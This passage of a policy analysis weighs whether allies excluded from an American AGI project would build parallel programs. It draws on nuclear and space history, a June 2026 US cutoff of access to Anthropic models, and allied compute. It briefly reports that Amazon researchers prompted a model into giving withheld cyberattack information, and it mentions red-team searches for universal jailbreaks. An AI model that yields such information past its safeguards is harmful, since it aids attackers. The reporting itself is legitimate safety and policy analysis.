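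France also agreed in 1957 to develop nuclear weapons with Italy and West Germany, two other excluded allies. De Gaulle canceled the arrangement when he returned to power the next year because he did not want to arm other countries, least of all West Germany. Allies shut out of an AGI project could have the same trouble pooling their efforts if they distrusted each other as well as Washington.

Including an ally can make its arsenal easier to influence even when it does not stop the program, as the contrast between Britain and France after 1958 shows. Both countries built nuclear arsenals, but Britain gave up on making its own long-range missiles and bought American ones, and it still relies on American missiles today. Lanoszka argues that this gave Washington some influence over the British force, although Britain kept the ability to use it alone. France accepted no such dependence, and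 in 1966 it left NATO's military command.

### Symphonie and Ariane

The space case began with Intelsat, the American-led organization that ran the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat's 1964 founding agreements did not allow rival regional systems. European governments considered threatening to build one, but realized they lacked the technology and joined on the best terms they could get.

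In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie. They planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European countries had been developing since the early 1960s. But Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and after another failure in 1971 the two governments had to ask the United States for a launch. The US government agreed on the condition that they use the satellites only for experiments, because a commercial service might have taken business from Intelsat. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

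In July 1973, European ministers agreed to fund a new rocket, Ariane, with France paying the largest share. It first flew in December 1979. Nine of the first version's eleven launches succeeded, and by 1983 Ariane was carrying satellites for Intelsat.

Supporters of Ariane used the dispute over Symphonie to argue that Europe could not rely on American launchers. As with the British bomb, the ambition came before the restriction, since France had put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1965. But exclusion probably made more difference to Ariane. Europa had just failed, Britain had lost interest in a European launcher, and some West German officials would have been content to buy American launches. If the United States had offered to launch any European satellite on ordinary commercial terms, France would have found it harder to get its partners to pay for Ariane.

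This case is in some ways closer to AI than the nuclear ones. The Americans restricted a service with great commercial value, and the Europeans wanted a reliable supply more than American blueprints. But Ariane created little danger. A rocket that can launch satellites can be adapted to carry warheads, but France already had nuclear missiles. The United States lost customers and influence because of the parallel program, but the program gave adversaries little worth stealing.

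### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began to work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, when President Nixon was withdrawing American troops from the country. According to Lanoszka, the program was still at an early stage when the Ford administration acted to stop it between 1974 and 1976. South Korea was vulnerable to American pressure because the United States accounted for most of its debt and trade. It had also come to rely on imports for more than 50% of its energy, up from less than 10%, and it needed American reactors and fuel for the nuclear power it planned to use to meet growing energy demand. Washington also pressed foreign suppliers not to sell South Korea sensitive equipment.

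The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, told his British counterpart that he had orders to threaten President Park Chung Hee with the loss of all economic aid and of the American nuclear weapons based in South Korea. The country gave way and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring such weapons. In return, President Ford promised Park that American troops would stay.

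The settlement did not last long. President Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw the roughly 40,000 remaining American troops. Around the time of Carter's election, Park reportedly told an adviser to develop the full range of nuclear industry quietly, and his government set up a new nuclear fuel institute. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists were still doing forbidden experiments in the early 1980s. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to deter an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to get rid of it later.

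Taiwan began its nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Canada sold it a research reactor that could make at least ten kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for roughly one or two bombs. Taiwan also needed a plant to separate the plutonium, and in the early 1970s it signed a contract for one with a West German company. American officials objected to both governments, and the West German government got the company to cancel. Taiwan continued the program until 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who had been informing for the CIA, left for the United States and Washington made Taiwan close the reactor.

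The United States offered neither ally a share in its own weapons program, and it stopped both from building weapons alone. In the formula for total risk, this policy removes both d, the extra risk from each member, and the m parallel programs. If it works, total risk is therefore lower than under either inclusion or ordinary exclusion. But Washington had to find the programs, watch them for years and threaten allies it also wanted to reassure. Taiwan's case took more than two decades.

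### Guarantees and threats

Scholars disagree about why most allies stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. A common view is that a security guarantee makes the weapons unnecessary. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a guarantee is not enough, because an ally in danger can never be sure it will last. The protector also has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works best against an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

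Gerzhoy tests this on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, and West German forces had physical access to American nuclear weapons under NATO arrangements, but West German leaders still wanted their own. They gave up after American threats and promises. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing and repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

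Miller also points out that Gerzhoy does not settle how much reassurance an ally needs. Troops and consultation were not quite enough for West Germany, whose interest in a bomb revived when President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO members to run a nuclear fleet together. This episode is some of the best nuclear evidence for giving allies a share in governance. The West Germans seem to have valued a role in controlling the weapons, and the prospect of one helped hold back a national program.

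Lanoszka is more skeptical of threats to abandon an ally. If an ally wants the bomb because it fears abandonment, such a threat should make it want the bomb more. Lanoszka examines West Germany, Japan and South Korea in depth and five other allies more briefly, and finds that economic and technological pressure works better. The documents also contain no unambiguous American threat to end the alliance with South Korea. Some allies stopped for their own reasons. Australia, for example, pursued a nuclear option in the 1960s but gave it up after a Labor government came to power that preferred to spend on health care and universities.

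Scholars also disagree about how hard the United States tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Francis Gavin, a historian, argues that this goal was as central to American strategy as containing the Soviet Union. Lanoszka replies that presidents often put other aims first. In the 1960s some American officials wanted to use Britain's financial weakness to end its nuclear force, but President Johnson declined because he needed British help with defense commitments elsewhere.

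There are too few cases, each with several possible causes, to settle which kind of pressure mattered most. But Gerzhoy, Miller and Lanoszka agree that protection alone did not stop allies from wanting nuclear weapons. An American promise to share the benefits of AGI might not stop allies from wanting their own AGI either.

### Whether help spreads weapons

Researchers have also studied whether helping a country with nuclear technology makes it more likely to build a bomb. If it does, including allies could create the programs it is supposed to prevent.

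Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) uses a statistical comparison of countries over the second half of the twentieth century to show that those that received "sensitive assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig defines this as help with weapon design, large transfers of weapon-grade material, or help with plants that make such material. Ordinary civilian help had no clear effect. By contrast, Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which draws on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, finds that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats.

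Governments that already want a bomb may seek out more help, which complicates the findings of both studies. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, because researchers cannot observe what leaders intend. The studies reach different conclusions about civilian aid. Both find that sensitive help makes a bomb more likely, but this is the less surprising finding.

For an AGI project, the closest equivalent of sensitive assistance is access to weights and training methods. An ally whose engineers had learned those methods could leave and build alone, as Britain did after 1946. Letting an ally use finished models is more like civilian aid and would teach it much less, though it could still distill them.

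One of Kroenig's cases also shows how a parallel program can spread a technology further. From the late 1950s, France helped Israel build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, which became the basis of Israel's nuclear arsenal. The French government chose to share the technology for its own reasons and did not need American permission.

### Why some allies built and others did not

The table compares the allies on the three conditions that seem to matter most. The judgments are rough, and each country's situation changed over time.

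| Ally | Ability to build | American guarantee | American leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | High, with Los Alamos veterans | None in 1947 | Large, but mostly unused | Bomb in 1952 |
| France | Fairly high | NATO, which its leaders doubted | Small by the late 1950s | Bomb in 1960 |
| Canada | High | Informal but very credible | Large, not needed | Never tried |
| West Germany | High | NATO, with many American troops | Large | Gave up in the 1960s |
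| South Korea | Low, relied on imports | Treaty, with troops leaving | Very large | Gave up, with relapses |
| Taiwan | Moderate, relied on imports | Treaty, weakening | Very large | Gave up in 1988 |

Allies needed the ability to build a technology themselves, but ability alone was not enough to make them do it, since Canada and West Germany could have built nuclear bombs and did not. Ability mattered most in space, where European governments accepted Intelsat's terms in 1964 because they could not yet build a rival system.

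Britain and France could both build nuclear weapons, doubted that the United States would protect them, and faced no American pressure strong enough to stop them. Leverage over an ally helps only if the president is willing to damage the alliance by using it. Britain was relying on a $3.75 billion American loan when Attlee decided to build the bomb, but Washington did not use the loan to stop him.

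Exclusion from the technology is a weaker explanation than any of the three, because nearly every ally was excluded and most built nothing. Lanoszka counts five NATO allies, out of fourteen, that had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Two of the five, Britain and France, built them. If eight allies shut out of an AGI project acted at the same rates, about three would consider a frontier program and about one would complete it.

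k would be lower still, since Britain and France might have built bombs even as partners. In the worked example of total risk, inclusion had to prevent about 1.3 programs to break even if only one leak in five gave a thief something new. The nuclear record suggests that it would fall short. If every leak were useful, preventing a quarter of a program would be enough, which the record makes quite plausible.

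There are two reasons to think that more allies would build AGI than built nuclear weapons. First, NATO members could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection without owning any, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AGI. Guaranteed access to the models is the obvious candidate, but a president could cut it off in an afternoon. Lanoszka finds that allies judged American promises largely by the troops on their soil, which a president could not withdraw overnight. Second, a frontier AI program might pay for itself, unlike a bomb, so a government could start one for the same commercial reasons that helped to produce Europe's Ariane rocket.

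But these programs were slow. Britain took almost six years from its decision to its first nuclear test, France took a little over five from its first working groups, and Ariane took more than six from funding to first flight. If AGI is only two or three years away when Washington shuts its allies out, an ally that starts a program in response will probably finish too late to matter, unless it already has a strong AI company to build on.

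## The June 2026 cutoff of allied access to American models

In June 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two of the world's most capable AI models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. This was the first time Washington had used its power to switch off foreign access to American AI, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Compared with the nuclear and space cases, which unfolded over decades, this episode is a much smaller test of whether excluded allies build their own systems, but it involves AI rather than another technology.

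### Eighteen days

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were under export controls, Axios reported. The order covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic did not explain why, but it probably could not tell which of its customers in the United States were foreign nationals, since an email address and a credit card do not show citizenship.

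By the next day both models were switched off. A round of talks between officials and Anthropic ended on June 15 with the controls still in place. According to Chatham House, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 on June 26 to a small group of trusted companies and agencies, all of them American. On June 30 the Commerce Department removed the controls on both models, and by July 1 Fable 5 was again available to the public worldwide. Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, stayed restricted to selected organizations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign ones.

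The controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again whenever it saw fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

### Washington's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, but press reports have supplied many. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5 on June 11. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get the model to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the test.

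The government had good reason to take this seriously. Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, so officials presumably knew what a model of this class could do for an attacker. A fault in the safeguards would also explain why they refused to exempt allies. Exempting Britain would have reopened the model to millions of people without fixing the fault, and a hostile intelligence service could have used a British account. One official called exemptions "completely illogical", even for a close ally, in a New York Post story that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. The same official said the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere.

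Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. The demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Before the launch, the company, the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually. After the June 15 talks, officials still believed that users could disable some of the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, a story on a University of Georgia site.

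Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. But the government did decide quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Restricting access by nationality was an odd response to a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could type the same prompts as a foreign one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted to cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and used export controls to do it. If so, the allies lost access because Washington wanted to withdraw the model altogether, and it had made no judgment about whether it could trust them.

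On either reading, the stated fear was about what users might do with a finished model, not about allied governments leaking the weights or training methods. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about d, the amount by which each ally admitted to a shared project raises the chance of a leak.

One part of the order did affect development. Foreign nationals inside American laboratories are crucial to building new models, and AI Frontiers compared keeping the controls to telling Anthropic to stop building new models. An AGI project that barred allied citizens as well as allied governments would have the same problem from the start. It could exempt individual engineers, but it would then admit many of the insiders that exclusion was supposed to keep out.

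### How much allies lost

The loss was small for most European users. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers judged comparable to Fable 5, was still on sale, and open-weight models were only months behind. European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administrations. The main exception was cyberdefense, where Mythos could help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers used them.

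Many people also expected the controls to end soon. AI Frontiers predicted on June 19 that Washington and Anthropic would reach a deal, and they did eleven days later. A government has little reason to start a years-long program to replace a product it expects to get back in a month.

The allies had also lost only a product, not a place in an AGI project, so their response was probably weaker than it would be to real exclusion. But the order showed every government how easily Washington could cut it off, and lifting the controls did not undo that. Allies had long known that they depended on American technology, but as Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan, they had "never really felt" it.

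Politicians, some of them running for office, reacted loudly, but their statements committed nobody to spending anything. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Two leading figures of the nationalist right, Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined the calls for European AI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability "the central question" for national defense. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power in a consortium with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, which is close to what proponents of including allies fear.

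Some Europeans drew the opposite lesson. Wachter doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and preferred smaller, more efficient models. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was better off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because their safeguards were too weak. But she also warned against relying on access that a foreign government could cut off.

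### Asking to be let back in

The quickest official response came from the British government, which lobbied the White House over the weekend after the order to exempt British citizens and companies. The Telegraph first reported the lobbying, and its source said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which draws on the same report, adds that officials expected to lift the controls for every country at once or not at all. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but the official who spoke to the New York Post gave much the same answer, and the controls did end for every country at once.

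Britain had more reason than any other ally to expect an exception, because it has shared secrets with Washington the longest and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Other allies could reasonably conclude from Britain's exclusion that a close relationship would not protect them from a future cutoff.

At the G7, some governments also tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries cutting-edge models that others could not get. The scheme would remove some of the resentment that exclusion causes, and it would add very little to the attack surface because allies could only use finished models. Chatham House warns that it would also make countries outside the scheme, including some American allies, more afraid of falling behind. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati minister, told Axios that partners should help set the controls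 instead of having them imposed.

A narrower version of this already existed in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had shared Mythos since April with organizations that secure important software. Anthropic had said it would add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and it went ahead with the expansion after the controls ended. Glasswing lets allied defenders use a dangerous model under supervision, but it doesn't guarantee allied governments access, because Anthropic chooses the members and the Commerce Department can overrule it.

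Accounts differ on when the EU got access to Mythos. AI Frontiers wrote on June 19 that the EU had obtained it about two months after the first American organizations. But on July 1, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU was still in talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing and was using a specialized OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime. The two accounts are consistent if AI Frontiers counted an offer as access. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days.

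The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began hands-on testing of Mythos 5 only "after months of talks", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The EU therefore went without the strongest model for months, though the order was in force for only 18 days of that time. Slow negotiations with a private company, as well as a government ban, can keep allies from getting the strongest models.

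### European plans before and after June

The EU announced several large AI plans in the second half of 2026, but their dates and funding suggest that they were not all responses to the cutoff.

| Plan | Announced | Connection to the cutoff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological Sovereignty Package | June 3 | Came nine days earlier | €422 billion sought over ten years, with the sources unsettled |
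| Seven AI gigafactories | Call for bids on July 30 | Plans existed before June | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed |
| Industrial AI program of 19 countries | September 17 | Probably in preparation before June | Over €10 billion planned |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Still being set up in December | Part of a push that leaders linked to American and Chinese restrictions | €50 billion planned, dependent on private investors |
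| European Future AI Initiative | December 2 | Part of the same push | Over €1 billion to start |

The Commission published the first plan on the list before the order, so that plan cannot have been a response. It included a law meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was already saying that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids. Tariffs and President Trump's demand for Greenland had made European governments nervous well before June, and several had begun to move public offices off Microsoft's systems.

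The gigafactories are large data centers, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centers. But AI Frontiers had already complained in June that the EU had scaled the plans down and was moving too slowly. The idea did not come from the cutoff, though the cutoff may have made the call for bids more urgent.

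Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion for the gigafactories is committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The gigafactories would still use American chips, so the US government could delay them with the same kind of order it used against Anthropic. The Biden administration had proposed chip controls that treated much of eastern Europe less favorably than western Europe.

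The program described in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) is meant to build a European AI ecosystem for industry. Nineteen governments rarely agree on a joint subsidy program in three months, so its preparation very likely began before the cutoff. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would invest in AI, chips and space companies. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum looks like all promise* that the EU tends to deliver when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and to miss its targets when it relies on private investors. The fund relies on private investors, and the gigafactories rely on them for two thirds of their budget.

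The clearest official link to the cutoff came at a summit in Paris in early December. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Those restrictions surely include the June order, but also China's limits on mineral exports. Eight companies at the summit, including the French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, agreed to work together. Mistral and ASML plan to build computing capacity for advanced models in Europe.

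None of this amounts to an allied AGI project, but the June cutoff may have shortened the time allies would need to start one later. If the EU fills all seven gigafactories, it will have at least 700,000 advanced chips on its territory, and a government that already has the data centers can begin a frontier program much sooner than one that must first build them.

### The European Future AI Initiative

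The nearest thing to a new parallel program is the European Future AI Initiative, also reported as the European Future AI Lab. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on December 2, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a French presidential press release. The nonprofit research laboratory will pool public computing power and private money. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint effort to work on frontier models and rely less on American and Chinese providers, with operations expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

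The founders have announced more than €1 billion for the first stage. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million of seed money over five years. The member countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of the smallest permitted gigafactory. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power from a single supplier.

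The laboratory's aims differ from those of an AGI project. Its founders want to keep researchers in Europe, produce new startups, and fund research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities, including work beyond large language models.

Membership in an American project would satisfy few of these aims. If Washington had offered the seven countries membership, their engineers might have moved to the United States, which is the opposite of what the founders want. European startups would have gained little from methods that their governments had promised to keep secret. The seven would probably still have wanted a laboratory at home, though it might have had more trouble recruiting. So even if the cutoff helped bring the initiative about, the initiative adds little to k, the number of parallel programs that including allies would prevent.

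The initiative also raises an unusual security question because its founders have committed it to open science, and anyone can use published methods without having to steal them. Publishing does little harm while the laboratory's work trails the best American models. But if the laboratory found a training method that put it ahead of the American companies, publishing it would give it to every competent developer in the world, including Chinese ones. Keeping the method secret would require vetting and guarded networks, which are hard to reconcile with open science and with a plan to turn researchers into startup founders.

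The laboratory is months from opening, and the legal body through which the member states would own it still needs approval. If American officials are worried about leaks from allied programs, they could offer to help secure the laboratory now, before it holds much worth stealing.

### Closer ties with Washington

Some allies moved closer to the United States while the controls were still in force. In the last full week of June, the EU and several European governments signed on to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Israel already belonged to it, and India had joined in February. The talks must have begun before the cutoff, so the signings, like the Technological Sovereignty Package, were not a response to it. Still, the Europeans could have delayed signing in protest but did not.

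The EU also sent a delegation to the United States to prepare regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, though Regnier said European laws were not up for negotiation. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were joining Pax Silica and using American systems where they could. Where they could not, he said, "We'll build around."

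This hedging only partly fits either camp's prediction. Brookings argues that the cutoff "brands allies as adversaries" and will lead them to treat the United States as one. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, made the milder forecast to Nolan that unilateral control may give Washington more leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend on it less in the long run. Events up to December fit Iwry's forecast better, as the allies kept buying and cooperating while spending, or at least promising to spend, somewhat more on their own technology.

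The allies also have leverage they have barely used. The machines, materials and factories behind advanced chips are spread across the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. AI Frontiers doubts that Washington can keep restricting models while it relies on those countries for parts and on Britain for testing. It also suggests that Europe quickly build data centers and rent them to American companies, which are short of computing power, so that cutting Europe off would hurt those companies too.

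That strategy would make another cutoff less likely but would change the leak risk. If American companies served their best models from European sites, those sites would hold the weights and become targets, even if no European government had joined an AGI project or trained its own frontier model.

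## How close to the frontier an allied program could get

How much a parallel program adds to the total risk depends largely on v, the chance that a leak from it gives a thief something new. That chance depends on how far the ally and the free alternatives each trail the best American developers.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Chinese companies publish near-frontier open-weight models that cost very little to obtain. Suppose these models trail the best American ones by six months. A French model nine months behind would then be worse than one a criminal could already download. A French model three months behind would be worth stealing, but only for about three months, until an open-weight model matched it. A Chinese intelligence agency would have even less to gain from the theft, because it could also use Chinese companies' unreleased models.

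An allied program therefore has to get ahead of the free models and then improve fast enough to stay ahead.

### The case for a joint program

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and 27 co-authors including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues in detail that allies could reach the frontier. It proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. None of these countries could pay for a frontier program by itself without something like a wartime economy. A group might manage it, because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it. Ten countries could split the cost of one training run and all use the result.

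The Blueprint projects these costs for the leading developer:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projection starts from the training run for xAI's Grok 4 and the cluster for its Grok 3. It leaves out salaries and assumes that costs keep growing at their past rates. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable and cite far higher forecasts, such as Amodei's expectation that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

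By the Blueprint's count, the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the partners to close the gap of almost 14 to one with the United States in the short term. They propose that the partners instead bet on a few promising methods, as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France did when they came fairly close to the frontier for less money.

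Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from countries other than the United States and China, or work in one now. Good salaries and a commitment to responsible development might bring many of them home. But that count of possible recruits is generous, since it includes people such as an Indian-born engineer who has worked in California for twenty years. It also relies on citations, which measure the influence of published research, while much of the skill in running very large training jobs is unpublished. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta fell short of the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A new public laboratory could easily have the same problem.

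Data is a smaller obstacle. Most of what developers train on is already public, and the partners could share the main expense, which is paying experts to label and correct examples.

The Blueprint concludes that pooled computing power would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. Keeping up matters more for proliferation. If freely available models trail the frontier by six months, a partnership that built only one frontier model in five years would have weights worth stealing for about six months of that time.

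### The gap in 2026

The Blueprint took its chip counts from a database of computing clusters kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The database evidently missed most of the world's chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, puts Europe's share at about 5%, which would be around a million H100s.

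But the ratio has hardly changed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, which is about 14 times Europe's current share.

The allies' chips are scattered and mostly in use, though a million chips would be enough to train a frontier model if they were concentrated in a few places and free for that purpose. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. No large cluster is publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

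Europe is adding capacity, but slowly. Europe 2031 forecasts that this capacity will grow roughly tenfold, while Europe's share rises to about 8% in 2028 and falls back to just over 5% by 2031. Even if European governments had decided this year to build much more, most of the addition would not have arrived until 2030 or 2031. The Blueprint counted on five of the EU's gigafactories by 2027, but the Commission did not ask for bids until July 2026.

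Training runs, on the other hand, have stayed fairly affordable. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, which is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Blueprint's figure of $1.1 billion for 2026 may therefore be a little high. Several American allies could pay for such a run out of their ordinary budgets.

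But the final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went into the final runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. If the same ratio held in 2028, a developer that did one $6.6 billion final run would spend about $66 billion on research computing that year. By comparison, the European Future AI Lab is starting with a little over €1 billion.

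### Rich companies that still trail

Even American companies have needed more than money and chips to reach the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Of the five, only Google makes models that rank with the best, though the comparison is a little unfair because some of the others rent many of their chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX is a clearer case because it now owns xAI and the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee, and its models still trail the best.

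Allied governments would have fewer resources than the leading American companies. Brookings puts the 2026 capital spending of five of these companies at more than $700 billion and argues that scattered national projects "measured in the low billions" are unlikely to change the balance. Europe has 35 national language models, none of them competitive (Kostanic 2026). A European Commission contest will choose a single proposal for a frontier model of at least 400 billion parameters, but that does not solve the shortage of chips.

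South Korea has done well for its size. Its science ministry reports that the country produced eight of the notable models on Epoch AI's list in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Brookings judges that the Korean models are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. Japan has a narrower goal. Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, plans to train models for robots and factories on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If Japan took the lead in that field, its models would be worth stealing, though less so for China, which is already strong in robotics.

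*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan by a group of independent European experts, prioritizes guaranteed access to foreign models over a European frontier program because a successful program would be extremely expensive. The heads of two European AI companies disagree. In *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Arthur Mensch of Mistral warns that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it quit. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so, but the June cutoff gives his warning some weight.

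An allied program may also have little time. The EU's envoy for industrial AI said in November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If Europe 2031's forecast is right, few of the data centers a new program would need could open by then.

### American control of the chips

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that "sufficient computing power" in practice means American chips. Their plan assumes the United States will keep selling those chips to a partnership meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

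According to Brookings, Washington could respond to a joint allied effort by attaching conditions to export licenses for advanced chips, tightening the terms on which American cloud companies rent out computing power, imposing tariffs on semiconductors, or using its security ties to discourage governments from taking part. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so an ally could not easily avoid this pressure by making its own chips.

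An allied program couldn't buy enough AI chips from China either. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

Washington might be able to slow an allied program without a formal ban. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American companies cannot get enough AI chips. An American official could encourage suppliers to fill American orders first, and the ally would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate rather than a result of the shortage.

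Brookings, citing Reuters, reports that the State Department drafted a letter in August to tell governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a new AI organization led by China, but the wording is broad enough to cover an allied AGI project. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

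Chip controls would not stop an ally from using the chips it already owns, so a program with a full data center could probably finish the model it was training. Allies could also retaliate. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into AI systems. The *Transformative AI Strategy* urges willing European states to exploit such chokepoints, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has only limited leverage of this kind. Brookings advises against using it as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid.

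If Washington used its control of chips, it could probably keep most allied programs behind the free models, and leaks from those programs would matter little. It similarly stopped South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear weapons programs without offering either a share in its own. But chip controls work best before an ally has filled its data centers, when the program still looks harmless and punishing a friendly government is hardest to justify.

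### How a lagging program can still spread capability

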